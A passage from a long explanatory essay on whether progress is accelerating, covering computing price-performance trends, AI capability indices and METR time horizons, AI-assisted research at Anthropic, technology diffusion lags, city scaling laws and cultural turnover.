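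| What a dollar buys | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 1890–1960 | 7 years | Gray |
| All computers | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | Gray |
| All computers | 1985–1999 | 1 year | Gray |
| Server processors, throughput | 2000–2005 | 1.2 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Server processors, throughput | 2005–2015 | 2.8 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Server processors, throughput | 2015–2022 | 6.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
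| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.2 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The last four rows measure different things, so they can't reliably show a slowdown followed by a new acceleration. Comparing chips within Epoch AI's data is safer. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.7 years over those nine years, the same rate as in the latest three years.

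Short periods are especially misleading because chips arrive in generations. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Prices also include profits, so a fall in Nvidia's margins could look like technical progress. Google's TPU v6e, which Google buys at close to manufacturing cost, gave the company about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025.

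Some observers still see the old acceleration. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that Kurzweil's curve continued essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023, and objects to forecasts that assume a doubling time of two or three years. Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 770-fold between 2016 and 2025, roughly 20 times the gain between the P100 and the GB300. On a chart that begins in 1900, the formula climbs through almost 22 powers of ten and this shortfall takes up about 6 per cent of the height, so the curve can look unbroken even though the doubling time has been nearly twice what the formula requires.

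Progress in storage has slowed more clearly. Besides the slowdowns in DRAM and hard discs, Muehlhauser and Rieber found in 2014 that SRAM, a fast type of computer memory, had been getting cheaper more slowly since 1990. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the memory attached to each year's best GPU grew by 30 per cent a year, but memory per dollar grew by only 6 per cent, doubling about every 12 years. GPU memory is costly and built for speed, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary discs.

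Communication is the least settled of the three. The 30 per cent growth in GPU bandwidth is for data moving between a processor and the memory beside it, and Magee and Koh's series covers cables. A rush to build one part of a network can also easily be mistaken for a general acceleration. In 1995 the writer George Gilder predicted that installed bandwidth would triple every year, and in 1999 Gray thought that this had been too pessimistic. Yet Hilbert and López estimate that the world's two-way telecommunication capacity, which is a different measure, grew by only 28 per cent a year.

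Computing per dollar grew faster than exponentially over the whole century, as the 2011 study found, but its doubling times have fairly clearly stopped shrinking. They lengthened after about 2005, and the best recent figures are still longer than those of the 1990s.

### Why a forecast counts for more than a fit

A curve with as many parameters as data points can fit every point and still predict the next year badly. Penalties for extra parameters, such as BIC, reduce this danger, but they use only the data to which the curve was fitted. The better method, which forecasters call out-of-sample testing, is to fit each curve without the latest years of data and see which one best predicts them.

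Gray's figures stop in 1999, so later prices can serve as the hidden data. Each forecast in the next table starts from the actual level in 2000. The double exponential and hyperbolic forecasts extrapolate the change between his last two doubling times.

| Forecast from Gray's figures | Doublings between 2000 and 2022 |
|---|---|
| One exponential since 1890 | 7 |
| The rate of 1985–1999 continues | 22 |
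| Double exponential | 46 |
| Hyperbola | infinitely many by 2009 |
| Measured for server processors (throughput) | 9 |

The exponential, a straight line on a log scale, gives the best forecast, even though it missed the computers of 1955 by a factor of 5,000. The faster-than-exponential curves follow the bend in the past data but forecast far worse. Switching to GPUs doesn't make their forecasts accurate, since even a doubling every 1.7 years would have produced only 13 doublings, too few to match them.

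The straight line's success was partly luck. It doesn't explain why progress slowed, and in the same test run from 1985, it would have predicted much slower progress than occurred over the next 14 years. A fair comparison of methods needs many technologies and many starting dates. Nagy and colleagues later ran one on 62 technologies, and simple exponential trends did nearly as well as the best formula.

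### Physical limits and the price of a factory

None of the fitted curves includes the causes of progress, and some of those causes have ended. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so designers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. When it ended, clock speeds stalled, and chips have since gained speed partly by using more electricity. The best data-centre GPU drew about 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

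Other gains can happen only a few times. Using half as many bits for each number usually doubles a chip's speed, but Nvidia's newest chips already work with 4-bit numbers, so only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit. Nvidia also made its chips larger until they approached the biggest area that manufacturing equipment can print. It now joins several pieces of silicon into one processor, which increases both speed and cost.

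Fundamental limits, such as the maximum rate at which any physical system can change its state, may be much further away, but accelerating growth would reach them sooner. If computing could still improve a million-fold, steady doubling every two years would reach the limit in 40 years. Hyperbolic growth starting at the same rate, with a B of 0.1, would reach it in about 22 years.

Money may run out first. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, a $10 billion factory would cost about $10 trillion after 30 years, while a world economy growing at 3 per cent a year would grow only 2.4-fold. A shared roadmap helps chip makers time their investment, but they can bear the rising costs only while their sales grow as fast, which would mean 26 per cent a year.

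## Whether AI capabilities have sped up since 2024

AI could be speeding up even though the chips it runs on are not. Developers have spent far more on computing, found better ways to train their models, and begun to use those models in their own research, the kind of feedback that Kurzweil's law depends on. Ability has no obvious unit, so researchers mostly rely on an index built from test scores and on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, but it is much less clear that either has kept speeding up.

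### An index built from test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No single benchmark works for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Even steady progress also looks uneven on a single benchmark. If a model's odds of answering correctly rise about sevenfold each year, its score might go from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98. The first three scores alone would look like an acceleration, and the last three alone would look like a slowdown.

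To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a. The expected score is

score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A computer finds the values that best match all the recorded scores. Some models took both an old test and a new one, and their scores make it possible to compare the two tests. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model.

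To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that raised the record score. It fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, tried 5,000 dates for the join, and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 85 per cent, which Epoch's summary rounds to 90.

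Two lines fitted Epoch's data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, but not overwhelmingly. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better on the Bayesian information criterion in about 80 per cent of the samples. The 90 per cent range is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The data for the slow period are also weak. The score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could be anywhere from 115 to 133, a range equal to two years of progress at the earlier rate.

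Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. But the first of these models, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after all the likely break dates. The explanation could still be right, because Epoch forced the two lines to meet, and a sudden jump late in the year would therefore pull the join to an earlier date.

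Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data on each of four measures of AI capability, then checked how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly bending curves did about as well, so the test confirms a speed-up but doesn't identify its shape.

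The fourth measure, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so AI ability in law or management may not have sped up as much.

### A step or a rising rate

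If progress were still accelerating, the index should have risen faster in 2026 than in 2025, and faster in 2025 than in late 2024. The table shows how the record score rose from one leading model to the next. The last score is Epoch's for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

| Period | Record score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1 |
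| April to December 2024 | 127.3 to 142.3 | 22 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 142.3 to 150 | 12 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | 150 to 167 | 16 |

The fastest rise came in 2024, after a year in which the record barely moved. Epoch AI estimates the trend from September 2024 to September 2026 at 14 points a year, slightly below its estimate of 15.5 for the period up to December 2025. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points, so a slow increase in the rate from 12 to 16 points a year could go undetected. But a single step in 2024 fits the scores better than a rate that keeps rising. Epoch notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with one break allows, so the step could have taken a year or more.

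Whether steady growth in points means steady progress depends on how points are defined. In Epoch's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. This gives points a meaning within the tests, but a different formula would space the scores differently and could turn a straight line into a curve. The index also has no true zero, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 was 19 per cent more capable than GPT-4.

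Revenue does have a natural unit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. It sped up because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a larger share of it, not because either Anthropic or OpenAI grew faster. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The same thing happened when specialised chips came to dominate the world's computing capacity.

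### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, measures ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually tries each task eight times, and METR (2026) fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was 12 hours. The horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only a little over an hour.

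METR (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon means a model can replace 12 hours of human work half the time, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. METR adds that models usually finish much faster than people do.

Epoch's points can also be converted into doublings of the time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. At that rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every six months, and 15 points a year means one roughly every three months. A straight line on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to a roughly constant doubling time, so the change of slope in 2024 counts as acceleration but the steady rise since then does not.

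### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite and published *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which gives the following doubling times, with 95 per cent ranges where METR reports them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

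Acceleration could explain why doubling times get shorter as the window narrows, but so could starting the window just after a flat period. On the revised tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out those eight months, when the horizon barely changed.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of time window. On the original suite, the ranges for the whole series and for the years since 2023 overlap widely, so growth could have been steady throughout. On the revised suite, the top of the range since 2023 is just below the bottom of the original suite's range for the whole series. The models were the same, but METR's estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened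 the line between them.

Doubling times calculated from only a few months of data are almost useless. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from six months of data ending in February 2026, and 100 days from data since 2024. Such figures vary so much because the estimate for even a single model is very uncertain. METR's best estimate rose from 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of 158 days. But METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so even if the o3 estimate were exact, the doubling time could be anything from 86 days to about 450.

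*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the ranges are too wide to separate models whose abilities plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This criticism is fair for models released a few months apart, but too harsh for those two. Their ranges barely touch in METR's original figures, and because both models faced the same tasks, some of the errors cancel in a comparison.

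In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20 per cent at the 50 per cent level. Spread over the seven or eight doublings since 2024, this lengthens the doubling time by only a few days. Other problems are larger:

- People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. METR's staff estimated the rest, and such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more.
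- When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint outwards. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have come out at 9 hours instead of 12, although it would have done strictly better.

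Most of these problems inflate the newest horizons more than the old ones, so they exaggerate recent acceleration, but they do not remove the longer trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is taken as 7 hours instead of 12, the doubling time is 5 months, still shorter than the 6.4 months for the whole series.

METR's measure has become less reliable as models have improved. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged suite was close to saturation, meaning that models had mastered most of the tasks. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours. By May, METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and in June it described its own figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

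Epoch avoids this problem by adding new tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks in July, seven of which feed the index. But researchers tend to write tests that are too hard for current models but within reach of later ones, and developers then train their models on the skills the tests measure. Both practices can make progress look faster than it is. They affect METR's tasks as well as Epoch's benchmarks, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

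### Forecasts with shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the shape of this curve a public controversy. In one version of their forecasting model, they assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect, B, of about 0.15.

The usual argument for an upward bend in the curve is that longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks involves planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. Also, a machine that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so the curve would have to bend upwards before that point.

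The second argument is weaker than it seems, because the infinity depends on how the horizon is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's human testers, who also fail many long tasks. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of more than 800,000 years, but the figure would be 36 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

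A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in 2025 that the *AI 2027* curve had little support in past data and reached infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. The arithmetic supports the second objection. Because each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the curve always reaches infinity in ten times the time the next doubling takes, whether today's horizon is an hour or a second. The date therefore depends on the current doubling time, which METR can measure only roughly, and on the 10 per cent figure, which was largely a judgement.

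Past data do not show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking, as in this curve, or fell once in 2024. If the curve passes through both GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 and its doubling time shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, the doubling time falls from about 190 days in 2023 to about 94 in early 2026. METR's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024 fit this curve quite well, but they also fit a single drop in 2024. By February 2027, the time horizon would reach about 180 hours if the doubling time stayed at 94 days and about 480 hours if it kept shrinking. That gap is not much wider than the error in METR's estimate for a single model.

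### AI that works on AI

AI may now be doing enough research to speed up its own development, which is a reason to expect a rising rate of progress even if the past curve is ambiguous. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold the company has set itself as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.

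In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

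Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8).

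That result is hard to reconcile with the steady 14 to 16 points a year at the public frontier. One reason for the difference is that the figure of 1.9 depends on models Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document, the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 without the newest of these models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models can itself steepen a trend if they are dated by the end of training and older models are dated by release, which comes some months later. With a gap of three months, steady progress would look like 15 months' worth in a year, or 1.25 times the old rate, which is too little to explain 1.9.

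The size of the estimated speedup depends on the comparison used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also says growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later year look like an acceleration.

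Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He added that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The twofold speed-up at Anthropic is a serious estimate by independent researchers, but others cannot yet reproduce it from public evidence.

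### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

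software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

To double progress through labour alone, Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour, including work done by AI. If research compute also doubled, twice the labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more computing for its researchers when they become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. AI arguably still caused the extra purchases, but the distinction matters for the future because a loop that needs ever more hardware can grow only as fast as a company can buy it.

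Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

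Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding tools alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. For instance, if research depended equally on code and on everything else, eight times as much code would multiply research output by √8, or about 2.8. But this assumes that each line is as useful as before, and AI often writes more lines than a person would. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

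Anthropic also publishes an index of automation, in which its own models rated Claude as having "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, its steep early rise is weak evidence of how fast the last and hardest tasks will be automated. The tasks Claude led were also not necessarily finished any sooner.

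A controlled trial would be better evidence than any of these figures. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI. The tools have improved greatly since, but METR (2026) considers the results of its follow-up unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the measured benefit is probably too small.

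### Results that would separate a step from a rising rate

Epoch's index is the simplest public test. Its 90 per cent range for the trend after April 2024 was 13 to 18 points a year. If the best released model, from any developer, gains 13 to 18 points between September 2026 and September 2027, a single step up in the rate remains the better description. A gain of well over 20 points would show that the rate had risen again, if it also appeared on benchmarks Epoch was already using in 2026. If Anthropic's doubling is real and spreads to other developers, the gain should be closer to 30.

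Time horizons could provide a second test, but only with a new set of tasks that take people weeks, and with human completion times for most of those tasks. METR would also have to run older models on shorter tasks from the same set, so that the effect of changing the test isn't mistaken for faster or slower progress. A doubling time that stayed near 90 days would support a one-time step up in pace. A fall to about 60 days by the end of 2027, measured over at least a year, would support the shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027*.

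Neither test would show that AI caused the change. To test that, a developer could give similar teams the same computing budget, let only some of them use its newest model, and compare how much each team improved a training method. Anthropic has promised to analyze its own pace of progress. Its analysis would be most useful if it included such experiments, along with the scores and training dates of the unreleased models on which METR's estimate depends.

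## Whether social change keeps pace with technology

A better AI model changes little outside the laboratory until people use it, firms reorganise around it and lawmakers respond. The common-cause claim holds only if these steps speed up as well. Most social measures have an upper limit, so researchers look for signs of acceleration in shorter delays, quicker turnover and busier days.

### How long an invention takes to arrive

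*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

Few countries recorded when their first telephone or tractor arrived, so economists estimate the date from how use grew afterwards. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, did this for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The use of a technology usually climbs steeply after it arrives and then flattens towards a steady trend. If growth in use is slowing faster in one of two otherwise similar countries, that country probably started later. On a chart, a later start shifts a country's curve to the right, and the size of this shift gives the diffusion lag. Lighter use shifts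 the curve down, which, after allowing for national income, gives what Comin and Mestieri call the intensity of use.

They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. The remaining lags averaged 42 years.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 1909 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 1881 |
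| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 1925 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 1921 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 1987 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 1989 |

Later inventions had shorter lags. In Western countries, the lag fell by 0.76 per cent for each year later the invention date, which halves it about every 90 years. Elsewhere it fell by 1.06 per cent, which halves it about every 65 years.

Shrinking lags between invention and arrival can make society speed up even if invention doesn't. The 25 inventions span 204 years, but their average arrival dates span only 108, from the telegraph in 1881 to the Internet in 1989. A typical country therefore received new technologies almost twice as fast as inventors produced them. This effect has to end, because a six-year lag can shrink by at most six years.

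The choice of technologies probably exaggerates the trend toward faster spread. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies that had already spread widely in both rich and poor countries. An invention from the 1980s that takes 50 years to spread could not have met that condition, so the data include only the inventions from that decade that spread quickly.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated the work for the World Intellectual Property Organization in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, and found an average lag of 41 years. Solar power took 56 years to arrive, longer than the car, although it came seven decades later. But for inventions made after 1990, the lag fell by 5.7 per cent with each later year of invention, about six times as fast as before.

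That figure is based entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive upgrades of one technology. Fink and colleagues also date each of them from its commercial launch, but date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a 1973 prototype. Counting from the launch leaves out the slow years of development. The electric car's 37-year lag is doubtful for another reason, because it puts the average arrival in 2010, when the data begin.

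### Present everywhere, used unequally

Newer technologies reached poor countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them widened. Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones on average. This relative intensity falls by 0.5 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, so it is about 40 per cent lower for a technology invented a century later.

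The gap in use matters for living standards. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, a 3.9-fold increase in the ratio. When Comin and Mestieri put only their estimated lags and intensities into a growth model, the simulated ratio grew 2.9-fold.

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a given technology converges by about 4 per cent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both results can be true if latecomers quickly close much of the gap once a technology arrives, then settle at a level well below that of rich countries.

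Fink and colleagues report that the gap in use has started to close for inventions made after 1990. But these inventions are again the three mobile networks, and the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Coverage can't exceed 100 per cent, so late starters will catch up as they extend their networks. The evidence that technology arrives faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that societies everywhere now absorb it faster.

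### Faster lives in bigger cities

If contact between people speeds up both invention and daily life, the effect should be strongest in large cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, tested this by comparing cities of different sizes. They fitted the formula

Y = Y₀ · N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as wages or patents, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, the total rises in step with population. If β is above 1, larger cities have more of it per person. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

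| Measure | β | Amount per person in a city ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs, US | 1.34 | 2.2 times as much |
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 1.9 times |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 1.4 times |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 1.3 times |
| Household electricity, Germany | 1.00 | the same |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 0.7 times |

Walking speed also rises with a city's population, with an exponent of 0.09, so people in a city ten times as large walk about 23 per cent faster. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that similar exponents for such different things point to a single social process. This similarity is some of the best evidence for the common-cause claim, because wages, patents and walking speed have little obvious connection.

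In their own figures, research jobs rise faster with city size than patents do, so researchers in large cities appear to produce slightly fewer patents each. Large cities may have more patents per person simply because they attract researchers. If so, moving more people into cities would not speed up invention as much as the exponent implies.

The link to acceleration comes from an equation for a city's growth. If supporting one inhabitant costs R a year and adding one costs E, then

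dN/dt = (Y₀/E) · N^β − (R/E) · N.

With β above 1, a large enough city grows hyperbolically. Resources run out before its population reaches infinity, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation restarts the process. The time before each crisis is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β − 1). With β at 1.15, Bettencourt and colleagues' rough formula gives about 50 years for a city of one million and 35 years for a city of ten million. They conclude that major innovations must come at an accelerating rate to keep a city growing.

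This is a claim about what growth requires, and the required innovations may not arrive. Bettencourt and colleagues offer the history of New York's growth rate as evidence that such innovations do arrive. They also cite Kurzweil for waves of technological change, so their argument doesn't independently confirm his. New York's later history fits the equation badly. The city had 7.9 million inhabitants in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020, but it didn't collapse or stop getting richer.

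The exponents also come from comparing different cities at about the same time, so they don't show how one city changes over time. In 2025 Arianna Salazar-Miranda and colleagues compared film of public spaces in Boston, New York and Philadelphia from 1980 and 2010, and found that pedestrians walked about 15 per cent faster in 2010. Two dates can't show whether the increase was accelerating. Population growth alone could hardly explain the increase, since with an exponent of 0.09 a city would have to grow almost fivefold for its inhabitants to walk 15 per cent faster.

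### Shorter crazes, familiar music

Researchers can test this more directly in culture by measuring how long topics stay popular. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) recorded the 50 most used hashtags, the labels users attach to posts on a topic, on Twitter every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics peaked at about the same level of popularity but rose and fell more steeply.

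They found similar changes in phrases from a century of books, 40 years of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and comments on the discussion site Reddit, but almost none in citations of physics papers or visits to Wikipedia articles. The sampling effect that Perreault described, in which change looks faster over shorter intervals, can't explain the rise because each series uses a fixed interval, such as a day or a week.

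To explain the steeper bursts, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model in which topics compete for limited attention. People copy what is popular, so a new topic grows until they tire of it and other topics take its place. If people produce and consume posts faster, a topic rises faster and they tire of it sooner, but its peak stays the same. To simulate the change on Twitter, the researchers raised the rate of production and consumption from 9 to 12 in the model's units. For a topic without competitors, that would shorten the burst by a quarter.

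In the model, a larger flow of content is enough to produce shorter crazes. The data describe crowds, so they don't show that anybody's attention span has shrunk. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) offer an even simpler mechanism. If people copy one another at random and occasionally invent something new, the turnover of a top-50 list depends on the length of the list and the amount of invention, not on the size of the population. A rise in the number of new hashtags could therefore speed up turnover by itself. Bentley and colleagues also found remarkably regular turnover in the most popular music, first names and dog breeds in the twentieth-century United States, which counts against a general acceleration of fashion.

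Ben Lambert and colleagues asked in 2020 how fast the content of culture changes. As Armand Leroi, one of the team, put it in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), people sense that culture evolves quickly, "but relative to what?" The team chose animals as the yardstick. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes the four collections they used:

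- 17,094 songs from the US charts of 1960–2010;
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States in 1950–2010;
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels from 1840–1890;
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* of 1960–2008.

For each collection, the researchers tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars in songs, the length of a car's wheelbase, or grief as a subject in novels. These traits generally changed at rates similar to those of finches' beaks and other animal traits that biologists had studied in the hope of seeing rapid evolution. Leroi's explanation is that audiences like what they already know, so guitar rock goes out of fashion and then comes back. Over 50 years, many such swings cancel out.

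Perreault reached a different result for archaeological artefacts. According to Scientific American, they changed about 50 per cent faster than animals from year to year. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the methods differ, and accept that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

The hashtag study and the song study can be reconciled, because items can turn over faster while their traits change slowly. Songs may leave the charts sooner, for example, but be replaced by others that sound much the same. Lambert and colleagues found that culture changes slowly, although a slow rate can still be rising. Their results rule out the popular idea that culture is changing very fast, but only a comparison of early and late rates would show whether the change has accelerated.

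### What people write in their diaries

Rosa's theory predicts that people will fit more activities into each day. *Speed-Up Society?*, a 2018 paper by the sociologists Oriel Sullivan and Jonathan Gershuny, tests this by comparing British surveys from 2000 and 2015. Respondents recorded what they did in each ten-minute slot of two days and answered questions about how rushed they felt. The researchers could use these diaries to count how often people switched activities and how often they did two things at once.

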